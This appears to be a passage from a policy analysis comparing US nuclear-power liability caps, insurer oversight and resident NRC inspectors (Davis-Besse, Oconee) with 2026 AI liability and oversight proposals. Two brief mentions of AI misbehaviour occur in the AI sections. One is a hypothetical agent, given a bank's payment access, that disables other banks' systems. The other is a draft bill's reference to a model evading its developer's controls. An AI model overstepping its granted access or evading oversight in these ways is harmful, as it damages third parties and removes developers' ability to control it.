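Premiums also implied a higher risk than engineering studies did. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that ANI's average premium in the 1980s implied a serious accident at least thirty times as often as the NRC expected, even if administration used up 60 percent of the premium. Insurers may have seen more danger than engineers did, or charged extra because they were unsure. They also refunded part of the premiums when losses were low. In 1983, ANI returned 37 percent of the premiums it had collected ten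 years earlier.

The subsidy gives a rough ceiling on how much extra safety spending full liability could justify. If damage above the cap averages $600,000 a year, as the Congressional Budget Office estimated, an owner made liable for it would gain at most that much each year by eliminating the risk entirely, so the cap probably has little effect on safety. If the 1990 estimate of $22 million is right, the cap could plausibly discourage major improvements. The evidence for choosing between the two estimates is weak.

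### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's experience shows that having no liability cap may change little. Its 1961 compensation law made reactor owners strictly liable and, unlike Price-Anderson, set no limit on what they owed. Heyes and Liston-Heyes mistakenly list Japan among the countries with caps. By 2011 an owner had to carry 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion) of cover for a large plant.

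In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. The plant's defenses were designed for less than 6 meters. Managers asked for more study and did not build a higher seawall, and in March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant. TEPCO faced unlimited liability but did not act on the warning in time. This fits the judgment-proof argument, because the possible damage was far more than TEPCO could pay. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, estimates Japan's liabilities from the accident at more than 15 times the whole American pool.

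After the accident, the government supported TEPCO with public money and took a controlling stake in the company in 2012, which revealed another limit on liability. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the loss of caution caused by expecting such a rescue. Shareholders lost heavily, but the threat of bankruptcy is hard to make believable when the government cannot let its largest utility close. Japan has kept unlimited liability since the accident and requires its other nuclear utilities to share the cost.

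Canada capped liability at a very low 75 million Canadian dollars, and its largest nuclear operator also performed badly. In August 1997, Ontario Hydro announced that it would shut down seven reactors after a report criticized its management and training and called safety only "minimally acceptable." But neither Canada's case nor Japan's isolates the effect of the liability rule, because Ontario Hydro was a publicly owned monopoly with no private shareholders to lose money, and Japan's regulator was weak.

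### What the insurers inspect and charge for

Reactor owners also answer to their insurers. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an insurance pool, inspect plants, review unusual events and evaluate planned equipment changes, according to ANI's *Engineering*. They recommend ways to make losses less likely and collect information for setting premiums. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO, the industry's own standards body.

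An insurer focuses most on the claims it expects to pay. Forbes (1980), a paper by an ANI employee, explains that workers' claims over routine radiation exposure were becoming a more realistic source of losses for the pool than a major accident. ANI's inspections concentrated on management and safety programs, including radiation protection. These inspections are useful but may do little to find the rare combination of faults that leads to a meltdown.

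ANI charges safer plants lower premiums. In the 1980s, it rated each reactor on radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and the condition of the containment. The rating could lower a reactor's premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent. If the same range applied to the 2025 average premium of about $1.1 million, the worst plants would pay about $550,000 a year more than the best.

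That is more than the cap leaves at stake in the backup-system example, but it is small for a business of this size. Atomic Insights estimated that a 1,000-megawatt reactor brought in about $744 million a year at 2006 prices. ANI also has no financial interest in whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, because its loss stops at $500 million. At present, private insurers have too little at stake in the largest accidents to take over the NRC's work. This is a problem for AIER (2026), a free-market institute that wants Congress to repeal Price-Anderson and leave safety and insurance regulation to private companies.

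The owners' mutual insurer, NEIL, has more reason to care about a serious accident at any one plant. It covers damage to the plants and the income owners lose while a plant is closed. Like any insurance, this creates some moral hazard, because an owner has less to lose from an accident if its policy would pay for the ruined reactor. But NEIL belongs to the companies it insures. The insurance rating agency AM Best says that NEIL aims to hold enough money to cover two losses at the full policy limit, and can also charge each member up to ten times its annual premium. A member that takes risks therefore puts its competitors' money at risk as well as its own, which gives them a reason to object.

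### INPO and the pressure from other owners

NEIL's members must belong to INPO, as Trout notes, so an owner that leaves INPO loses its property cover. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and rates it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings but discloses them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant scores badly has to face colleagues who know that an accident at that plant could hurt them all.

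INPO has no legal power to close a plant, and embarrassment does not always work. Joseph Rees describes the best-known failure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), a history of INPO that Trout relies on. Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's criticism of its Peach Bottom plant for years. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then thought the company's plans for improvement were inadequate and took the unusual step of sending its warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

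The case shows that INPO could reach senior managers, whom the NRC's findings about valves and procedures might never affect. It also shows how much INPO relied on the government, since years of private warnings had failed and the board acted only after the NRC ordered the plant closed. Rees and other researchers have judged INPO very effective, but it is hard to tell how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused, because its ratings are private and the NRC was tightening its own oversight at the same time.

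Shared liability gives owners a reason to support a body like INPO. Suppose each of the 95 reactors in the pool has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole fund. The owner of one reactor would then pay an average of about $1.6 million a year in retrospective premiums, 99 percent of it for accidents at other reactors. The owner therefore has very little reason to spend more on its own plant, but a good reason to want the other plants inspected.

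Retrospective premiums were probably not the main reason INPO worked. The maximum premium was only $5 million per reactor when the industry founded INPO in 1979, and it was still $5 million when INPO went to Philadelphia Electric's board in early 1988. Owners had more to fear from the public and the NRC, because either might have demanded that every similar reactor shut down after another serious accident. Losing a year of production would have cost an owner far more than $5 million.

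Sharing the cost of property losses through NEIL probably helps more, because it makes INPO membership compulsory in practice. But the most important thing owners share is a regulator that can close their plants. Owners would probably keep INPO even if Congress abolished retrospective premiums, but its warnings would be much easier to ignore if the NRC could no longer shut down a reactor.

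## Do resident inspectors catch what plant owners miss?

Resident inspectors sometimes catch what plant owners miss, but nobody has measured how often. They might improve safety by finding faults, by making plant staff more careful because an inspector may be watching, or by keeping the NRC informed about the plant. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and the best-documented one, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, is a failure. Residents there knew for years about signs of a leak that was corroding the top of the reactor, but they did not recognize what the signs meant.

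### Why the effect is hard to measure

The best test would compare similar plants with and without resident inspectors. That comparison is hard to make because the NRC posted residents at every operating site between 1978 and 1981. In the same period, after Three Mile Island, owners installed new equipment, retrained their operators and founded INPO. If plants became safer in the 1980s, the inspectors or any of these other changes could be the reason. Comparing sites that got residents early with sites that got them late would not help much, because serious accidents are too rare to show a difference over three years.

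Researchers therefore study more common events, such as violations of NRC rules. But the number of violations on record depends on the inspector as well as the plant. Suppose two plants each commit 20 violations in a year. If the inspector at the first plant detects 15 and the inspector at the second detects 5, the first plant will appear to have committed three times as many violations.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate the two influences using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. The study used Poisson models, which describe events that happen at random around some average rate. If a plant commits violations at a rate *v* and the inspector detects a fraction *d* of them, the expected number on record is:

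*d* × *v*

One plant's record shows only the product of the violation rate and the detection rate, but data on many plants and inspectors can help estimate each rate. Feinstein also allowed for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein could use the model to compare inspectors' detection rates and to test whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, the NRC's term for events it considers significant for public health or safety.

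This approach can show whether it matters who inspects a plant, but not what residents add, because it compares inspections with one another rather than with having no inspector. Residents are also harder to study this way than traveling inspectors. They spend nearly all their time at one site, so a long list of violations could mean either that the resident is sharp or that the plant is bad.

*Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), a study for the NRC, used data from the mid-1980s to predict six measures of plant performance in 1987 and 1988, such as emergency shutdowns and safety system failures. The data included violations, NRC ratings and owners' finances. A plant's own past performance was the most consistent predictor, and the other useful predictors varied from one measure to another. This suggests that inspection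 results alone were not a dependable warning of trouble. The researchers also cautioned that such patterns could not predict when a particular plant would have problems.

Comparisons of inspection hours can be misleading too. Davis-Besse received fewer hours than the average for single-reactor sites in its region in eight of the nine years from 1993 to 2001, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The regional office thought the plant was well run and sent its inspectors to plants with known problems. Simply comparing hours with performance could therefore make it look as if inspection makes plants worse. The number of findings is also hard to compare across regions, because regional offices have recorded low-level problems so differently.

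### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. Its reactor core sits inside a steel vessel whose bolted lid, called the vessel head, is 18 feet across and more than six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the equipment that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If leaking water turns to steam, it leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but acid that stays wet can dissolve carbon steel, at around four inches a year in some tests.

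In early March 2002, with the plant shut down, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. Acid had eaten away the steel that should have held it in place, leaving a cavity the size of a pineapple that reached down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) cites a preliminary NRC estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

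The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the leak had left signs elsewhere in the containment building:

| Sign | Normal level | What happened | How the plant responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from unknown sources | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8 in 1998, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | Repaired a relief valve and kept running, because the limit was 1 gallon |
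| Boric acid on the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 | Made cleaning a routine job |
| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | One change a month | Changes as often as daily, with rust on the filters from May 1999 | Changed the filters and moved the sampling points |

The residents knew about these signs, and so did their supervisor in the regional office, who recorded them many times in a daily logbook over about three years. In 1999, five inspection reports in a row discussed the leakage, and the last one noted that the source of the rust was still unknown. But the total leakage was within the NRC's limit, and the owner, FirstEnergy, had plausible explanations, such as the relief valve. That limit, however, applied only to leaks from unknown sources. The NRC allowed no leakage through the vessel itself, so finding the source mattered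 more than measuring the total.

The clearest warning came in April 2000, when the plant was shut down for refueling. A company report described about 15 gallons of red-brown boric acid on the vessel head and included photographs. The color indicated that steel was corroding. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the report to one of the residents. That resident told GAO that he did not remember this but would not have thought the photographs significant at the time. The other resident said he would have expected the company to clean the head before restarting the reactor.

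The senior resident inspector at the time told the NRC's task force that he knew about the deposits but remembered them as white. He did not investigate them or tell his supervisor. He had more reason than most to worry, because he had carried out the NRC's special inspection after boric acid completely dissolved one nut on a valve and most of another at the same plant in 1998. But he had been satisfied with FirstEnergy's plans to prevent more corrosion, so he trusted the company to deal with the head. FirstEnergy took the cleaning equipment away after a day, with the job unfinished, and reinstalled the head on schedule. Its own auditors praised the cleaning without having looked at the head.

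Other inspectors missed the problem too. A specialist from the regional office watched tests on the head the same week the company filmed the deposits, and checked the company's response to the report. A visiting team in 2001 read a one-line summary of the report and chose other problems to examine. The regional office was short of staff, and for about a year from November 1998, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC's standard inspector training did not specifically cover boric acid corrosion.

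After the NRC adopted its present oversight process in the spring of 2000, inspectors considered the leakage minor and left it out of their reports, although the reactor head was still corroding. Under the stricter test of 2026, inspectors could again leave out a serious problem because they consider it minor.

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that FirstEnergy had failed to give safety problems proper attention, that the NRC had failed to put together what it already knew about the plant, and that both, along with the rest of the industry, had failed to learn from corrosion at other plants. The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, put more weight on poor communication. He wrote in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) that a resident inspector had reported bad conditions to a regional manager, but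 that the information did not reach other managers who could have evaluated it. Headquarters had also not told the regions what it required plant owners to do about boric acid.

The two accounts, which seem to disagree about whether the resident told anyone, are consistent if he passed on the signs of leakage but not the deposits on the head. The supervisor's logbook supports this reading. The NRC's staff agreed in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) that the agency's programs needed to improve.

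### Why the NRC let the plant run for seven more weeks

The NRC asked for the inspection that exposed the cavity. In the spring of 2001, the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. That August, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant's next refueling shutdown, at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until February 16.

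The Inspector General criticized this decision in December 2002. He found that the NRC had made it largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The five commissioners rejected nearly all of these findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the agency's chairman replied that the staff had agreed unanimously that the short delay was safe. He wrote that the NRC's request had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the nozzle cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when it made the decision. The commissioners conceded only that the staff should have recorded its reasons sooner and better understood the precautions FirstEnergy had promised.

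The chairman was right that it is unfair to judge the decision by a hole nobody had seen, but GAO faulted the decision even on what the NRC knew at the time. The staff had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used guidance written for license changes. GAO's consultants said the staff's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC replied that its guidance was sufficient and that it has to rely heavily on owners for accurate information.

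The cavity was already years old, but the delay added seven weeks of operation with only the lining holding back the water. The resident inspectors did not make the decision to delay. Even if they had understood the rust, they would have had to persuade managers who were reluctant to close a plant on incomplete evidence.

### A fault that inspectors did catch

Oconee is a more encouraging example. In its review of the NRC's work in 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists credited the agency's on-site inspectors with catching a fault that the owner had decided not to look for. After a safety system on one of Oconee's three reactors failed a test, the owner repaired it but thought that identical parts on the other two reactors could not have the same problem. The inspectors kept challenging its reasons until it agreed to test those parts. They failed on both reactors, and the owner fixed them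 before anyone needed them in an emergency.

The praise is more credible because it comes from a frequent critic of the NRC. The same review of 2010 also covers 14 special inspections that the NRC launched after safety or security problems at plants. As at Davis-Besse, the owner of Oconee already had the first sign of the problem. Unlike at Davis-Besse, the inspectors did not accept the owner's explanation, and a quick test could show whether it was right.

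### Are residents too close to the plant?

The NRC reviewed its resident inspectors' objectivity in 1997 and concluded that its five-year limit on postings seemed to have helped keep them objective. But it offered no measurements, such as a comparison of what inspectors found in their first and fifth years at a site.

The NRC's own history allowed that comparison, because residents had no fixed limit on their time at a plant from 1984 until the agency restored the five-year limit in 1988. GAO prompted the 1984 change by arguing, among other things, that residents needed one or two years to get to know a plant fully. When the NRC later moved to a seven-year limit, it called the change a trial but had not yet worked out how to assess the effects.

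Rapid turnover left many plants with new resident inspectors in the 1990s. It also affected Davis-Besse, where two consecutive resident vacancies went to people who had not previously qualified as reactor inspectors. Residents also deferred to the company, but managers in the regional office, who did not work at the plant, shared the high opinion of it, and moving residents more often would not have changed the managers' view.

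*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, makes the broader accusation that the industry had captured the NRC, so that the agency served the companies it was supposed to regulate. Its most relevant evidence is a 1993 Inspector General report in which some inspectors said that they had been discouraged from finding violations and that those who did find them lost rewards and promotions. If so, the pressure came from their own managers, and a limit on postings would do nothing about it. But the complaints do not show how common this was.

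Most of POGO's other evidence concerns NRC headquarters. POGO reported that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring owners to do anything, and saw this as a way of dismissing problems. The NRC's rules let it close an issue if it records a decision that no new requirement is justified. Some closures were probably reasonable and others may not have been, but the total doesn't show which.

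The Union of Concerned Scientists complains instead that residents do not get enough help. It cites a 2014 survey by the Inspector General in which 79 percent of residents said their continuing training was adequate, but only 52 percent said they got timely, high-quality technical support. One in five could not easily find the right person at headquarters to ask. The Inspector General judged that support was generally sufficient, but these answers are worrying twelve years after Davis-Besse, where a specialist might have recognized what the rust meant.

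### How strong is the evidence for each benefit?

The case that inspectors catch what owners miss rests mainly on examples such as Oconee. These show that inspectors can find a fault the owner has missed or dismissed, but there is no good estimate of how many such faults they find. According to a GAO report quoted by POGO, plant owners, not the NRC, first identified all 16 significant events at plants in 1993. This is weaker evidence against inspectors than it seems, because operators usually notice at once when a pump fails or a reactor shuts down, and the count leaves out faults that inspectors caught before they led to an event. Still, it suggests that the NRC rarely knows about a serious event before the owner does.

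The evidence for deterrence is the weakest. Workers may well follow procedures more carefully when an inspector could walk in, but no study has isolated this effect. GAO reported that NRC inspectors found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, but nobody knows how many there would have been without resident inspectors. The Peach Bottom operators slept on duty more than five years after every operating site had a resident.

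Fines probably add little deterrence. The Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991) reported that plants had paid $18.5 million since 1987, or less than $100,000 per fine. The number of violations that led to fines had stayed fairly constant from year to year. By comparison, Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown and restart preparations cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. A resident inspector is more likely to deter an owner who believes a bad report could close the plant.

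The best-supported benefit of resident inspectors is the information they provide. The residents at Davis-Besse reported information steadily, and their supervisor wrote much of it down, but the NRC had no reliable way to recognize that several minor problems had one serious cause. GAO recommended that the agency develop a method for spotting early signs that safety at a plant was getting worse. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it too closely in managing plants. GAO answered that the NRC could analyze changes in an owner's performance without telling the owner how to run the plant.

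## Which AI proposals borrow from nuclear power, and what do they take?

Most AI proposals that draw on nuclear power take either the liability limit or the inspectors. No bill in Congress appears to offer developers a liability limit in exchange for accepting inspectors. Trout's plan takes the limit and the compulsory insurance. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for AI developers, similar to NEIL, which insures reactor owners. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) puts inspections and liability caps under one heading but discusses only the caps. The policy plan *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) takes the inspectors but leaves out the cap.

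The table also includes the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, two recent measures in Congress that would have the government check AI models. Their sponsors may or may not have had nuclear power in mind.

| Proposal | Does it limit what developers owe victims? | Does it put government inspectors inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's liability plan | Yes, with compulsory insurance | No; insurers would monitor developers |
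| Dattani's mutual insurer | Not by itself; members would share losses | No; the insurer would enforce standards |
| Kierans and colleagues | They suggest a cap as an incentive | No; a federal body would certify safety practices |
| Ball's private governance plan | Only in lawsuits over customers' misuse | No; private bodies would certify companies |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No | Yes |
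| SAFE AI Act | No cap announced; adds civil penalties | Outside checks, but no resident officials announced |
| MONITOR Act | No cap reported | Government approval before a model's release |

No row has a yes in both columns. Ball's plan comes closest to an exchange, but the overseers would be private.

### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

Trout's plan applies to "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the size of the damage, the way the system failed, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

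A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might qualify even if it did little damage, provided the same failure could easily have been disastrous. Someone would have to judge that, and the decision could hurt victims, as it did when the NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence."

Developers would be strictly liable for these events, though they could still argue that the person suing had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Trout thinks this is fair because developers can usually prevent such harm more cheaply than anyone else, and because they endanger other people far more than those people endanger them.

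Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent access to its payment system, and the agent disables several other banks' systems. It isn't clear who would pay at present, because Eastland reports that few precedents settle how to divide responsibility when both the developer and the user have shaped a model's behavior. Under Trout's rule, the other banks would claim against the developer, and nobody would have to argue about the first bank's share of the blame.

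The drawback is that the first bank would have less reason to restrict its agent. Trout accepts that users can help prevent harm, but cites research suggesting that they can do less as models become more autonomous. Exclusive liability also goes further than Price-Anderson, under which a supplier can still be liable for an accident even though the reactor owner's cover pays the claim.

### The reasoning behind a cap near $200 billion

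Trout supports a cap mainly because insurers need one. Without a limit, premiums for such a large and uncertain risk would be prohibitive, and Trout wants to keep them affordable because AI could also do a great deal of good. Trout would still set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves.

Trout suggests that a liability cap much higher than about $200 billion would not make developers more careful. The figure is an example rather than a calculated result, and is about twelve times the present Price-Anderson limit. Trout argues that a developer facing such a large loss would already have taken the precautions worth taking. A higher cap would raise the developer's premiums without making its models safer, so the developer would build less.

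Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $400 billion of damage, and its insurer prices the risk exactly. A further precaution would halve that chance for $150 million a year:

| Cap | Yearly premium without the precaution | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | No |
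| $400 billion | $400 million | $200 million | Yes |

Here the higher cap does make the developer more careful. Trout's argument works only if precautions like this one don't exist, or if they cost too much even for a developer with a $400 billion cap. Trout thinks that is likely but offers no data, and such data would be hard to find for an accident that has never happened.

Whether building less would be a bad result is also debatable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow progress. Anyone who agrees could see a higher premium as a useful way to do that.

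Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth far more than the $200 billion cap. If victims could reach the parent company's assets, the cap would reduce what Alphabet stood to lose, which is the opposite of what Trout intends.

### Why Trout would make insurance compulsory

Compulsory insurance is meant to correct for overconfidence as well as bankruptcy. If five companies estimate the same danger and their estimates scatter around the truth, the company with the lowest estimate will probably spend the least on precautions and release its models first, which may help it lead the market. The most successful developers are then likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risk, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Insurance makes each company pay an annual premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. Insurers also tend to charge extra when they are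 unsure, which helps offset the company's optimism.

If insurance were optional, the riskiest companies would be the most eager to buy it. Insurers would raise their prices in response, and safer companies would drop out. Requiring every developer to buy insurance prevents this and spreads the risk more widely.

Trout also expects insurers to supervise developers. In most markets an insurer has little reason to pay for safety research, because its competitors benefit too, and a customer who dislikes its advice can go elsewhere. But AI catastrophes could be so large that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money, as they did for reactors. A single pool could keep the benefits of its research and lobby for stricter regulation. It would also have to inspect what developers were doing. Trout suggests dealing with the pool's monopoly power by regulating its premiums or encouraging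 developers to form a mutual insurer.

Trout does not think insurers could fully replace regulators, but suggests they might do better than today's public institutions. The nuclear evidence for that is mixed, but an insurer responsible for $200 billion would have much more reason to look closely than ANI, which can lose only $500 million. However, Trout envisions government reinsurance or indemnity for risks that private companies cannot insure, and an insurer has less reason to prevent a loss when the government takes on more of it.

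### An insurer that developers own

Dattani, Trout and Kvist argue that ordinary lawsuits will not manage the risks of frontier AI. They say courts are slow and ill-equipped, and that most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. They propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research.

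As August described, outsiders usually learn of a failure only if the developer discloses it. Peer review could help, because a competitor that might have to pay for the next failure has a good reason to ask for the records, and its engineers can understand them better than most outsiders can.

The mutual resembles NEIL and INPO, which work partly because reactor owners can't easily leave them. If an AI developer could lawfully operate without the mutual's cover, it could quit when a standard became inconvenient. The proposal would be much stronger if combined with compulsory insurance of the kind Trout recommended in 2024. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a commercial interest in both ideas.

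### *Catastrophic Liability* and the missing inspectors

Kierans and colleagues come closer than most writers to treating nuclear liability limits and resident inspectors as one arrangement. In their passage on "Inspections and liability caps," they write that Price-Anderson gets money to victims quickly but might not cover all the damage. They do not say there what inspectors do. Later they propose that a federal body certify AI companies' safety practices, "following the lead of the Price-Anderson Act." They also say the act shows that caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily.

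The history does not support this very well, since an owner that broke a safety rule kept the protection of the 1957 cap. Congress could write an AI law under which a developer that lost its certificate also lost its cap, which might well encourage better practices. But this would be a new design, closer to Ball's plan than to the nuclear one.

The lessons that Kierans and colleagues draw from Fukushima are more useful. They cite Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures. The repeated cleaning of the air coolers at Davis-Besse is an American example. Kierans and colleagues worry that the same could happen when a company uses its most advanced models internally, where regulators can't see them. They want developers to record how they dealt with a danger and why they accepted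 certain risks, as well as whether they complied with the rules.

Good records could also protect a careful developer without any cap. American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed common industry practice. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Many other tugs had none either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry some legal weight. Records proving that a developer had followed such a standard would strengthen its defense against a negligence claim, but they would not help a careless developer, or any developer under strict liability.

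They also borrow a rule from nuclear power that, in their account, makes a reactor operator liable for harm a third party causes if the operator failed to keep the plant secure. They conclude that AI companies should remain responsible when other people misuse their models. Ball would protect certified companies from lawsuits over such misuse. Both proposals reward companies for meeting standards, but they differ on which harms to excuse.

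### Examiners, evaluators and auditors

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is the clearest attempt to borrow resident inspectors. It also models them on the federal examiners who already work full time at the largest American banks. Developers would have to accept the examiners by law, as reactor owners must accept inspectors, and would get no liability relief in return.

Other plans would give the government information without stationing anyone at a company. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would cover some of what happens before a model's release, but the government would depend on the company's own account, much as the NRC depended on owners' paperwork before it had resident inspectors.

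A third approach is to test each model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require testing by the Commerce Department's AI center. The center could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the center's staff and tools. The framework assumes that private companies will do the assessments, but the institute notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent.

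The center, called CAISI when the institute wrote those comments in June, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

For now, the White House relies on private auditors. At the end of September, President Trump said he and AI company leaders had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Reactor owners also pay for their inspections, but they cannot choose their inspectors.

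### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills: SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), frontier developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. The government could fine companies that broke the rules, and would have emergency authority to stop a model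 that posed "a serious and immediate danger." Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The announcement doesn't mention resident inspectors or a limit on developers' liability.

SAFE AI therefore combines outside checks with more financial exposure for developers, which is the reverse of the proposed exchange. In 1988, Congress made the Energy Department's contractors subject to civil penalties but also guaranteed them an indemnity. The sponsors of SAFE AI have announced penalties but no indemnity. But civil penalties go to the government, so they would not compensate anyone harmed by a model.

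Victims would still have to rely mostly on state tort law. The bills preserve stronger state laws, which suggests that they would also leave state tort lawsuits alone. A bill that offered the full exchange would have to override state law on damages, because a cap like Price-Anderson's must limit what victims can recover in every state. The sponsors of all three bills have so far chosen to preserve stronger state laws instead.

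Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in controlling releases, by requiring developers of advanced models to hold a license and get government approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The Act's requirement is closer to the license that reactor owners have needed since 1954 than to resident inspection. But an owner needs a license before starting a reactor, while a developer can use a model internally long before release, so a check at release could come too late for some of the dangers.

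The *FRONTIER Act* is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. The July text, which bears Representative Jay Obernolte's name, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version.

Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department also recalls the AEC's conflict of duties, because the department exists partly to promote American business.

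### What developers have asked for

The best-documented request from a developer is about when the government can block a model. In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

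Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. They would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Even then, if developers also choose their evaluators, an evaluator who hopes for more work may hesitate to report unfavorable results.

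The draft would override some state AI laws, which is a form of legal relief from state regulation rather than a cap on damages. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies the company had supported publicly since June.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" is a particular concern because a regulator that has to prove imminent danger may act too late. At Davis-Besse, the NRC would have struggled to prove this from what it knew before workers found the cavity.

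### The administration's refusal of a liability shield

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected liability relief for AI companies. On September 15, 2026, he told the House Financial Services Committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He repeated his position on CNBC the following week. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking for "a liability shield."

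There is better evidence that the administration refused this request than that a company made it. Bessent's remarks do not make clear which company asked, or on what terms. Pringle also describes Amodei's essay and an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both men wanted the government to help make AI development safer, but Pringle does not report either of them asking to be excused from paying damages.

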